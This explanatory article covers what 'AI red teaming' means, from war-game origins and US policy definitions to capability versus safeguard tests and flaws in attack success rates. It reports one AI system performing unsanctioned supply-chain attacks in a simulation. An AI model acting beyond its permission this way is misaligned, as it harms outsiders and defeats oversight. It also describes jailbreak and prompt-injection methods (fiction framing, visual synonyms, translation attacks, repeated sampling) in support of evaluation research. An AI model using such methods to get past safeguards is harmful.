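# How the term "AI red teaming" covers several different tests, and why its results are overtrusted

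## Where the term "red teaming" came from and how it reached AI

AI companies, journalists and officials say "the model was red-teamed before release" about many kinds of testing. "AI red teaming" is an umbrella term for adversarial or exploratory tests in which people or programs try to make an AI system misbehave or to find out what harm it could help somebody do.

The sentence could describe quite different events. Chemists may have spent weeks testing whether a copy of the model without safeguards could help someone make a nerve agent. Contractors may have spent two days trying to get the finished chatbot to break its rules. A program may have sent the model half a million questions while another program graded the answers. A committee may have reviewed a list of bad outputs and decided which ones mattered. Or a dozen employees may have spent an afternoon typing rude messages into a chat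 window. The sentence also omits the result of the test, so it would be true even if the model failed.

### From war games to computer networks

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game for officers that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red ones for the enemy. The American usage took shape in the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran military simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Defense Department set up permanent red teams with the more general task of challenging the assumptions in other people's plans.

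Computer security adopted the term before AI did. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency began using red teams to assess classified systems. These independent evaluators played the attacker and reported the weaknesses they found. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" for much the same work. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a present-day red team as one that tries to get into a building or computer network the way a real intruder would, while a blue team tries to keep it out. Such an exercise can include deceiving staff and is usually broader than a penetration test, an agreed, bounded attempt to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system.

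A security red team has a particular target, and everybody can tell whether the team got in. The goal is much less obvious with a language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. In a later post, CSET (2025) asks what it means to "break" a model. It could mean getting the model to produce an insult, a wrong answer, a leaked secret or a working recipe for a poison, and the people who care about one of these may not care about the others.

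### GPT-4 and DEF CON

AI developers had red teams for several years before chatbots became popular, but Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI had heard of red teaming unless they had worked in the military or security. Some researchers were already using the term in their own sense. For example, a team at Google DeepMind had one language model write questions that might elicit offensive replies from another model, Gopher, and called this red teaming.

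OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 brought the term to a wider public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the testing in a collection of case studies from its member companies. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and ended up with 41. Their fields included chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law, education, healthcare, economics and the study of fairness. They tested early versions of the model and versions with safeguards still under development, so a single exercise examined both what GPT-4 could do and how well those safeguards worked. OpenAI summarized the results in the GPT-4 System Card, its published document on the model's risks. The Forum calls the exercise useful for learning about a new kind of model, but not a comprehensive evaluation of every possible risk.

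In August 2023, the White House co-hosted the first Generative AI Red Team event, a public competition at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Thousands of attendees signed up to test eight language models from various companies. According to CSET, the challenges included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem, and getting it to reveal a (fake) credit card number. These are different kinds of failure, because the first could mislead an honest user, while the second gives a dishonest user a secret the model should have kept.

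Participants at the event typed sentences and didn't have to break into anything in the older sense. CSET reports that some experts thought this was closer to stress-testing software than to a security red team's work, and that even some organisers acknowledged that their use of the term was ambiguous.

### Models, products and what protects them

A model is the trained part of an AI system. It consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them, and it takes in text or images and produces more. A product is what the customer uses, such as ChatGPT or a bank's help assistant. It combines a model with other software, which may include standing instructions that the user never sees, a search tool, content filters and a login page. Hundreds of products from different firms can use the same model. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI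 and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, is therefore written for the producers of models, the companies that build systems on them, and the buyers of those systems.

Microsoft tested both a model and a product in the months around GPT-4's release, according to the Frontier Model Forum. More than 20 of the company's specialists in law, policy, engineering and security first tested the raw GPT-4 model, without Microsoft's protections, to find as many ways for it to go wrong as they could. A group of more than 50 later tested Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product to use GPT-4, in weekly rounds with protections in place. They already had the list of risks from the raw model but still found new ones. Results for a model do not fully apply to a product, or the reverse, because a filter in the product may block something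 the model would write, and a product that reads web pages has weaknesses that the model alone lacks.

A safeguard is anything that keeps a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and suspend the accounts of people who keep trying to get such help. The trained refusals are part of the model, so a copy of the weights includes them. Someone who runs that copy on a private computer avoids the filters and account suspensions, which are part of the product.

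A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards should block. It is often written in plain language, for example by presenting the request as a scene in a novel, so anyone with a chat window can attempt one. That is part of why jailbreaks attract so much attention. A successful jailbreak shows that the safeguards failed on that input, but it doesn't show that the answer would be useful to a criminal, because a model can comply and still get the chemistry wrong.

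How serious a jailbreak is depends on who would use it. Testers describe that attacker in a threat model, which states who they are, what they want, and what access, skill and time they have. Anthropic's biosecurity testing in 2023, another of the Forum's cases, began with this step. The company worked with specialists to decide which kinds of misuse to prioritize, what obstacles currently hinder would-be attackers, and which tasks would show that a model could remove those obstacles. Over six months, it then spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who probed the model. Anthropic taught them how to jailbreak it and gave them a private interface without the monitoring that covers public users. This is a good way to learn what the model knows, but it gives little idea of how quickly the company would have caught an ordinary customer asking the same questions. The DEF CON visitor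 trying to extract a card number represents another kind of attacker.

### The definition in the 2023 executive order

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an order on AI that gave the term an official US meaning. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...", "often in a controlled environment" and together with AI developers. It adds that the testing is most often done by dedicated red teams, which use "adversarial methods" to look for problems such as "harmful or discriminatory outputs", "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", limitations, and risks from misuse.

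That definition is very broad. A "limitation" could be that the model writes poor Welsh. A team that searched only for racial slurs and a team that searched only for help with pathogens would both have met the definition, though neither would have learned anything about the other's subject.

The order's definition is just as loose about the testers. "Most often" allows for exceptions, and there are no requirements for the testers' expertise, number or independence from the developer. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that the definition is broader than the usual meaning in security, because it covers more than security flaws and does not necessarily require adversarial attacks.

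The definition is less clear about what testers can access. A "controlled environment" might be a laboratory copy of the model with every safeguard off, or it might be the public product behind a test account. The order's other definitions help only a little. They treat an AI model as a component and an AI system as practically any software, hardware or tool that runs at least partly on AI, including a finished chatbot. The order does separate a model's abilities from its safeguards when it defines a "dual-use foundation model", a powerful general model that could seriously threaten security or public health. Such a model fits that definition even when users receive it with safeguards meant to block the dangerous uses. The definition of red teaming has no comparable clause, so a reader who learns that a test met it still cannot tell whether the safeguards were on.

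The definition covers finding flaws but does not require anyone to fix them, test again or publish the findings, and it sets no pass mark. A different part of the order required developers of the most powerful models to report red-team results to the government, but that requirement did not change the definition.

### What is left of it in 2026

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 with Executive Order 14148, and the White House formally notified Congress that March in *House Document 119-28* (2025). The first sentence of the order's definition was still in NIST's online glossary in March 2026, under the entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*. The glossary cites the guide by Booth and colleagues, who had copied the sentence into their own glossary in July 2024 and credited the order.

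This is the closest thing the United States has to a standing official definition, and it is vaguer than the original. It omits the original's second sentence, which mentioned dedicated teams and gave examples of flaws. It also binds very few people, since companies outside government don't have to follow the NIST guide.

Other federal bodies define the term differently. The August 2026 version of the AI lexicon from the Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office calls red teaming an "evolving term" for "any of a number of specific testing exercises" that look for vulnerabilities or bugs. It still cites the revoked order as a source. *AI Red Teaming*, a late 2024 blog post by Spring and Bawa at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, defines it as "third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems" and describes it as one part of a larger programme of software testing. Microsoft's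 own staff were clearly red teaming by NIST's definition when they tested Bing Chat, but arguably not by CISA's, because they were not a third party.

Newer federal policy has not visibly settled what the term means. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks AI companies to voluntarily let the government examine certain advanced models before wider release. The summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains no new definition of red teaming and mentions the term only once, in a remark that participating companies may face more probing questions about their red-teaming results. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary testing framework, but it released neither the document nor the metrics, so the public could not check whether the framework defined the term (Wang, 2026,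 *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials still use the term. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, NIST's own AI centre, CAISI, applies it to contests in which participants devise attacks on AI models and their defences.

### Four activities under one name

Most of what people call AI red teaming comes down to four activities, and these are the frame of the whole text that follows.

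- Capability discovery is testing what harmful tasks a model can do or help with, usually with its safeguards off.
- A safeguard test is an attempt to get past the protections of a model or product to see whether they hold.
- An automated attack is a program, often another AI model, that generates and sends many attack attempts while a machine scores the replies.
- A severity rating is a judgement of how much harm a finding could do, sometimes against a threshold that somebody set in advance.

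Real exercises mix them. OpenAI's 41 experts did some capability discovery and some safeguard testing, depending on which version of GPT-4 they were testing. DeepMind's work on Gopher was an automated attack, but automation is only a way of running a test, and the same tools can search for dangerous knowledge or try to get past a filter. Specialists also conflate the tests. CSET, drawing on a workshop it held in December 2024, reports that people often use "red-teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", the practice of testing a system to understand what it can do.

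## Finding out what a model can do, and testing whether its safeguards hold

Capability discovery and safeguard testing are easy to confuse because both can involve giving a model requests about pathogens or hacking and recording its replies. If the tester wants to know how much the model understands about pathogens, a refusal gets in the way, and the next step is to ask the developer for a copy that doesn't refuse. A tester checking whether the public product would help a criminal counts the refusal as a result.

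### What separates the two tests

Testers doing capability discovery want to know what the model itself can do, so they usually switch its safeguards off. A finding is a success at a harmful task, such as writing a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). A null result means that the model didn't manage the tasks with the tools, time and instructions the testers gave it.

In a safeguard test, testers check whether the protections hold, so they use the product as customers get it, or the closest thing the developer can offer before release. A finding is any harmful help that the product should have withheld, even if the help is of poor quality. A null result means that the protections withstood the attacks the testers tried. It is not evidence about the model's ability, because a model can refuse a question about nerve agents in the same words whether or not it could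 have answered it.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) separately lists discovering new risks and stress-testing protections among the things outside testers do for the company. In its example of discovery, testers found that GPT-4o, a model that can speak, sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. In its example of stress-testing, testers got around the image generator DALL-E's defences against sexual images by using "visual synonyms", words for things that look like what the defences block. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release.

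What a test can show depends heavily on which version the testers get. An early copy without protections lets a developer learn the underlying risks, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that it is a poor guide to the safety of the eventual product. A pre-release copy with its filters on is closer to that product, but may still lack the monitoring and enforcement that would catch someone who repeatedly misuses it. Only the released product has all these protections, and testing it means waiting until the public can already use it.

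The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, switched off the protections on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to see whether the model would attack outsiders without permission during a simulated hacking exercise. The institute explains in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that the model's filters exist to block that sort of activity, so it would have learned less about what the model tried to do with them on. OpenAI likewise notes next to GPT-6 Astra's exploit-writing scores that they reflect a special level of access and "not the default production configuration".

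### Elicitation, or how hard the testers tried

Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability through tools, prompting, extra attempts or further training. A model that gets one try at a hacking task and can't run code may fail, even if it would succeed with a proper workstation and a day to work. A null result in capability discovery is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks an ability unless testers tried hard to elicit it.

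The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten times on one of its older tests, "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. The model completed the attack in three of the ten runs. If each run really had a 3 in 10 chance of success, an institute that ran the test only once would have had a 70% chance of reporting that the model couldn't do it. With three runs, the chance of that mistake would still be 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and with ten it would be below 3%.

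The token budget matters as well as the number of runs. Tokens are the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. AISI plots the average number of steps a model completes against the tokens it has used, with some runs going up to 100 million tokens. The plot shows whether a model had stalled or was still making progress when it reached the limit. If it was still making progress, it failed mostly because it ran out of tokens.

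Removing the safeguards doesn't guarantee that a test will show everything a model can do, either. Ahmad and colleagues point out that very early models, which haven't had the later training that makes them useful, are harder to work with and generally don't show the full range of what is possible. A team could test such a model with every protection off, find little, and badly underestimate the finished version. Leftover refusals cause a similar error if the scorer counts each one as an inability to do the task.

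This objection applies much less to a positive result, because a lack of effort can't produce a success. But the model may have seen the answers during training, which is why OpenAI built a second exploit test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. The task may also be easier than its real-world equivalent.

The result of a safeguard test depends on how much effort the attacker makes. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code that replaces permission requests with an automatic safety check. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to try to hijack the assistant through instructions hidden in material it would read. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then tried a targeted attack and succeeded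 roughly 60 to 80% of the time, on a small sample.

Both results can be right. If the 720 runs had been independent samples of one kind of attack, zero successes would put the true success rate for that kind below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. Rehberger used a different kind of attack, so the firm would have learned nothing about it by running its own scenarios more times.

### GPT-6.2 Astra in both kinds of test

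OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and outside organisations have published results of both kinds for it.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports the capability result. Zero Energy is the hardest cyber range, or simulated network for practising attacks, that the institute has built. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. In earlier ranges, the builders deliberately left a weak route for models to find. They left none in Zero Energy because they wanted to test whether models can find and exploit a path on their own, according to the companion abstract, the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

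The models began on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no login details. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that they were given nothing but their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Headlines featured its best run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

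The safeguards were off, and several other conditions favoured the models. Automated defences were running, but no security team was watching or responding. Zorz adds that one of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and that the systems lacked the latest security updates. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes this as a head start, as if an intruder already had a foothold inside.

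These are serious limits on what the result implies for a real company, which might have noticed the intruder within 15 hours. They matter much less for the finding about ability, because the model repeatedly found its way through a fairly well-defended network with no human help, by a route nobody had planted. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them.

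GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every attempt at the same test. According to Thesis9, AISI cautioned that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have changed that. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers attacks on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones. This doesn't contradict its perfect result on Zero Energy, because the targets are different. But someone who had seen only the Elite score could easily have concluded that the model couldn't break into hardened systems.

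The safeguard result comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that also runs contests in attacking AI models. It puts the chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in one attempt at 1.4% when the attacker wants help with chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released around the same time, are 5.7% and 6.2%.

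In its contests, Gray Swan counts every message from a participant as an attempt. The company doesn't define "attempt" beside the chemical and biological scores, but those tests include attacks that take several messages, so there the word probably means one whole attack. Under either definition, the 1.4% figure applies only to someone who tries once and gives up. Real attackers can try again, and repeated attempts made a large difference in the contests, where only 2.8% of messages got through but 1,179 of 4,508 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at least once.

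AISI tested hacking, while the 1.4% safeguard failure rate is for chemistry, so the two results don't support the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into hardened networks but that its safeguards fail only 1.4% of the time. A filter that recognises questions about nerve agents may do nothing to stop a request for an exploit. The model's success against Zero Energy also doesn't show whether it knows any dangerous chemistry for the filter to block.

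GPT-6 Astra offers a better-matched pair, with a capability result and a safeguard result that both concern hacking. It beat Zero Energy with its safeguards off, and SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's own testing it declined 91.5% of hacking-related jailbreak attempts, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers biology tests on several versions of the same underlying model. One had no biological safeguards, one had its external filters off but kept its trained refusals, and others had the full set of safeguards that customers would get. SecureBio found the model highly capable in biology, but with no clear jump over earlier models. It also tested requests about evading screening, presumably the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The versions with full safeguards refused every time, while the early version with only its trained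 refusals almost never refused.

A tester with access only to the full product would have seen a perfect record and missed that one of its two layers was barely working. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version whose trained refusals blocked every request in the set. The testing ran from 26 October to 13 November, so a statement that "the model" refused or complied could have become false within a week.

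### Reading the two results together

With both tests done on the same model and the same kind of harm, there are four possible combinations.

| | Safeguards held | Safeguards broke |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability found | Supports: a safe release depends on the protections, and they withstood these attacks. Does not support: the model is harmless, or would be without them. | Supports: an attacker with the testers' skill and access can get dangerous help. Does not support: ordinary users can do it too, or somebody already has. |
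| No dangerous ability found | Supports: two separate searches for trouble came up empty. Does not support: the ability is absent, or better attackers would fail. | Supports: the protections are weak and need repair before a more capable model relies on them. Does not support: the attackers obtained dangerous help. |

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra belongs in the upper-left cell, at least for the screening requests. The Zero Energy and Gray Swan results can't share a cell because they concern different harms. A jailbreak that produces incorrect chemistry belongs in the lower-right cell. It embarrasses the developer and may be a warning about the next model.

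The lower-left cell is the most reassuring and also the easiest to reach by accident. If the people looking for dangerous abilities used a copy of the model that still refuses, they will find no ability, and the people testing the safeguards will find that the safeguards held. These look like two reassuring results, but both may come from the same refusal.

Many published tests establish only a model's row or its column in the table, not both. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98 to 100% of attempts, across weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. One successful jailbreak had been public since the previous model and needed no changes. These results put DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the right-hand column. Its row depends on how good its answers are, which a bypass rate doesn't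 measure.

"Held" and "broke" are also cruder than the evidence, and GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% fits neither label. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) addresses this by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Of four leading models tested under the same conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A price is easier to compare with a threat model than a percentage is, since $300 would stop almost nobody with a serious plan. The two models that held were tested only against the attacks FAR.AI tried, so other attacks might still break them.

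### Two grounds for a release

A developer can argue that a release is acceptable because the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, in which case jailbreaks don't matter much. Or the developer can concede that the model has the ability and argue that safeguards will keep that ability from people who would misuse it. Jailbreaks then matter a great deal, and so does every safeguard between the model and an attacker.

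OpenAI moved from one argument towards the other with GPT-6 Astra. Before release, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top level on OpenAI's scale of hacking ability, so it expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and OpenAI launched it with tighter limits on risky cybersecurity help and extra vetting for anyone who wanted fewer limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports capabilities and safeguards separately, so readers can at least see which argument each result belongs to.

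The argument from safeguards no longer holds if somebody publishes or steals the weights. The new holder can run the model without the developer's filters and account suspensions, and can train away the refusals. SecureBio's version without biological safeguards had the same underlying model as the others, so the knowledge doesn't depend on the protections. After a jailbreak becomes public, a developer can patch a filter on its own servers but can't change copies of the model on other people's computers. OpenAI's security controls are therefore part of the case for release, because a perfect score in a safeguard test gives little assurance if the weights are easy to steal.

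After a model's weights are published, the argument that it lacks a dangerous ability holds up better than the argument that its safeguards work. It can still fail, because anyone with the weights can try to draw out the ability with better tools and further training, for as long as they like. Filtering training data is relevant to both arguments, because it is a safeguard that works by keeping the model from learning dangerous material. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists it among the interventions that developers use against extreme misuse, alongside later training, monitoring, access control and tests before release. If filtering works, testers would see an inability rather than a refusal, and a stolen copy of the model would have the same inability, at least until someone taught it the missing material.

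Even when one company guards its weights well, others may publish a model with similar abilities. In internal tests in 2025, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the leading ones by 6 to 10 months in hacking ability, and it later measured narrower gaps. The institute cautions that these gaps don't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps by models such as Claude Mythos Preview. If they do, the leading companies' safeguards will have given people some months to fix vulnerable systems.

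### A trial that fits neither definition

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help people with little or no laboratory experience do virology. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. The 77 people in the first group could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet but no AI models. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

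The core sequence of tasks was growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Together, these tasks model how someone could make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial resembles capability discovery because it studied a potentially dangerous ability with the models' safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, turned off. But it tested a person together with a model, not a model alone. Hong and colleagues cite earlier benchmarks on which the leading models outperform experts at planning and troubleshooting laboratory work, so "the models lack the ability" would be a poor summary of the trial. It isn't a safeguard test either, since nobody had to get past any safeguards.

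Researchers call this an uplift study, and it measures how much more people achieve with the model than without it. The result depends on what the model knows, whether a beginner can get that knowledge out of it, and whether the beginner can then carry out the steps by hand. All three seem to have mattered here. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they struggled with assembling DNA, where the models frequently gave them wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while the people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

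The null result is also weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because only nine people completed the sequence. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. There are some signs of a benefit in the individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis added after seeing the data, they pooled all the tasks and got a best estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

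So the trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. It does not belong in the bottom row of the table as "no dangerous ability found", because a trained biologist might have spotted the wrong sequences and asked again, and newer models may make fewer such errors. In Zero Energy, by contrast, the models worked with no human at all, and AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

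## Automated attacks and what a success rate measures

Testing safeguards by hand is slow and expensive, so developers and researchers automate much of it. A program can try thousands of attacks overnight and calculate the percentage that succeeded. That percentage looks more exact than a tester's written notes, but two tests can produce very different percentages for the same model even when both count correctly.

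### How an automated attack runs

The tester starts with a list of harmful requests, called goals, such as asking for help building a phishing website. HarmBench, a standard list, has about 500. An attacking program, often another language model, varies each request in ways that might get past the safeguards, for example by rephrasing it. The program sends each version to the target, the model or product under test. A judge, usually also a program, reads the replies and decides which ones meet the goal. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of goals that the judge counts as met.

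*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) notes that older models often make better attackers, because newer ones tend to refuse to write harmful requests. The judge, however, should be as capable as possible, since it has to work out what a reply means and whether it is dangerous.

When the attacks come from a fixed list, a red teaming exercise resembles a scan for known weaknesses. In *Red team your AI model with garak* (2026), a tutorial for software developers, Aracan calls the free tool garak a "vulnerability scanner" and uses it to run a "red teaming scan". Her example is a team that has just built an internal chatbot on an open-weight model and wants to know whether it can be jailbroken. A scan suits that team well because it is cheap, runs on hardware the team already owns, and can be repeated after every update.

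A scan can only find failures that somebody thought to put on the list and that the judge can detect. Human testers can find failures outside those limits, as when they noticed GPT-4o imitating a user's voice, a problem that a list of harmful written requests would probably have missed. Srivastava and colleagues recommend using automation for most of the work and keeping human experts for the most complex or novel attacks.

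Human testers also tend to report different measures, such as how long a jailbreak took. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, its testers needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow set of biological misuse requests, and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A single success rate covering both would hide this difference.

### A percentage of what?

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an "attack success rate" is normally the share of goals met, however many attacks that took, although the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. If a program tries each of 100 goals 392 times and succeeds exactly once per goal, its success rate is 100% when the tester counts goals and about 0.26% when the tester counts attacks.

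Both ways of counting are in use. Srivastava and colleagues define the rate as the share of all inputs that produced a jailbroken reply. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a much stricter count, in which a goal is met only if every attempt at it succeeds, because the aim is to find attacks that work reliably. If an attack has a 50% chance of success each time, ten tries will produce at least one success 99.9% of the time and ten successes 0.1% of the time, and a paper could call either figure its attack success rate.

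Even more specific labels can have more than one meaning. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "Top-1" for the share of goals that at least one variant of an attack achieved, while others use it for the success rate of the single best variant across all goals. They also found that many papers define the rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code.

### Estimates and estimands

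Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft ask when it makes sense to compare two success rates, and they begin with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% of those on the old one. The researchers want to know the survival rate among everyone who might take the new treatment, not just the patients in the trial. That unknown rate is the estimand, and the 65% is an estimate of it.

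An attack success rate is also an estimate of the probability that a certain kind of attack would succeed on a certain kind of harmful request. To define that probability, testers have to state what counts as success, which requests they care about, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's access and resources. Chouldechova and colleagues call this a probabilistic threat model. Many studies instead go straight from a vague idea of "safety" to a list of prompts and a table of percentages.

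Two success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the estimands are worth comparing. A clinical trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate measures its estimand. A precise definition doesn't guarantee validity. A tester could define a harmful reply as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" and count those replies perfectly, but the count would have nothing to do with safety.

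The choice of requests can make a success rate invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large study of jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how subscriptions on adult websites work. The jailbreak study had reported success rates above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political activities, which OpenAI banned. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten political prompts, clearly not break it for two, and be borderline for the other seven. Several only asked whether the model could do something, so a model could answer "yes" without doing anything forbidden.

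### Best of 392 against a single try

Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example of a failure of conceptual coherence from a 2023 paper by Huang and others, who compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta. The new method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. The established method, GCG, runs a long computation to find a string of characters to add to the request. Huang and others reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that the new method was more effective.

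But Generation Exploitation collected 392 replies to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, while GCG got one. A scoring program chose the most promising of the 392, and the judge ruled on that reply.

If each try has the same chance of success p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a request succeeds 1% of the time, each try fails with probability 0.99. All 392 tries fail with probability 0.99^392, or about 0.02, so the chance of at least one success is about 0.98. The table gives the result for other numbers of tries and chances of success.

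| Chance per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | almost 100% |

A weak method with 392 tries can therefore outscore a much better one with a single try. The 0.89 and the 0.31 may both be accurate, but they don't show which attack is better. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries as well, using the different strings it produces as it runs.

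Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 replies to each request at every setting. The single-try success rate stayed near 0.2, except when they made the model's word choice extremely random. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily as randomness increased. Extra randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but gave a small chance to many others that had almost none before. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-try average, but over 49 tries the small chances added up to many more requests with at least one success.

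An obvious baseline for any clever jailbreak is therefore to send the plain request just as many times. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023 that is useful here only to show the flaw in the method. With 50 tries per request and the randomness turned up, the plain requests reached a success rate of 0.83. In the large study that supplied the prompts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 0.88 on the same model with about 50 tries, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but most of those methods may have worked no better than repeating the plain request.

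The 0.83 was measured on the same 160 prompts, including those about dating apps, and Llama 2 had already answered 31% of the prompts on a single try in the original study. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the model gave dangerous help with five out of six dangerous requests.

A later experiment found that changing the number of tries allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on a small open model. The first, which rewrote the request repeatedly, had a success rate of 64% when it could generate up to 25 replies, compared with 32% for the second, which could generate only one. When both could generate at most five, the first attack's success rate was 16% and the second's was 66%. The number of tries may not explain the whole reversal, because the first attack was also cut from five separate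 starting points to one.

### When the judge is wrong

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of replies, so automated attacks need automated judges. The simplest judge searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts any reply without one as a success. Another is a classifier, a smaller model trained on human ratings to recognise harmful replies. A third is a chat model given written instructions for grading.

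Nguyen and colleagues tried all three on eight attacks against three small open models, with 50 requests each. An attack that translated the requests into less common languages had a success rate of 96.0% according to the phrase search and 2.7% according to the chat model. It ranked first of the eight by the phrase search and last by the chat model. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 50 of the replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The phrase search had counted these as successful attacks because they contained no refusal.

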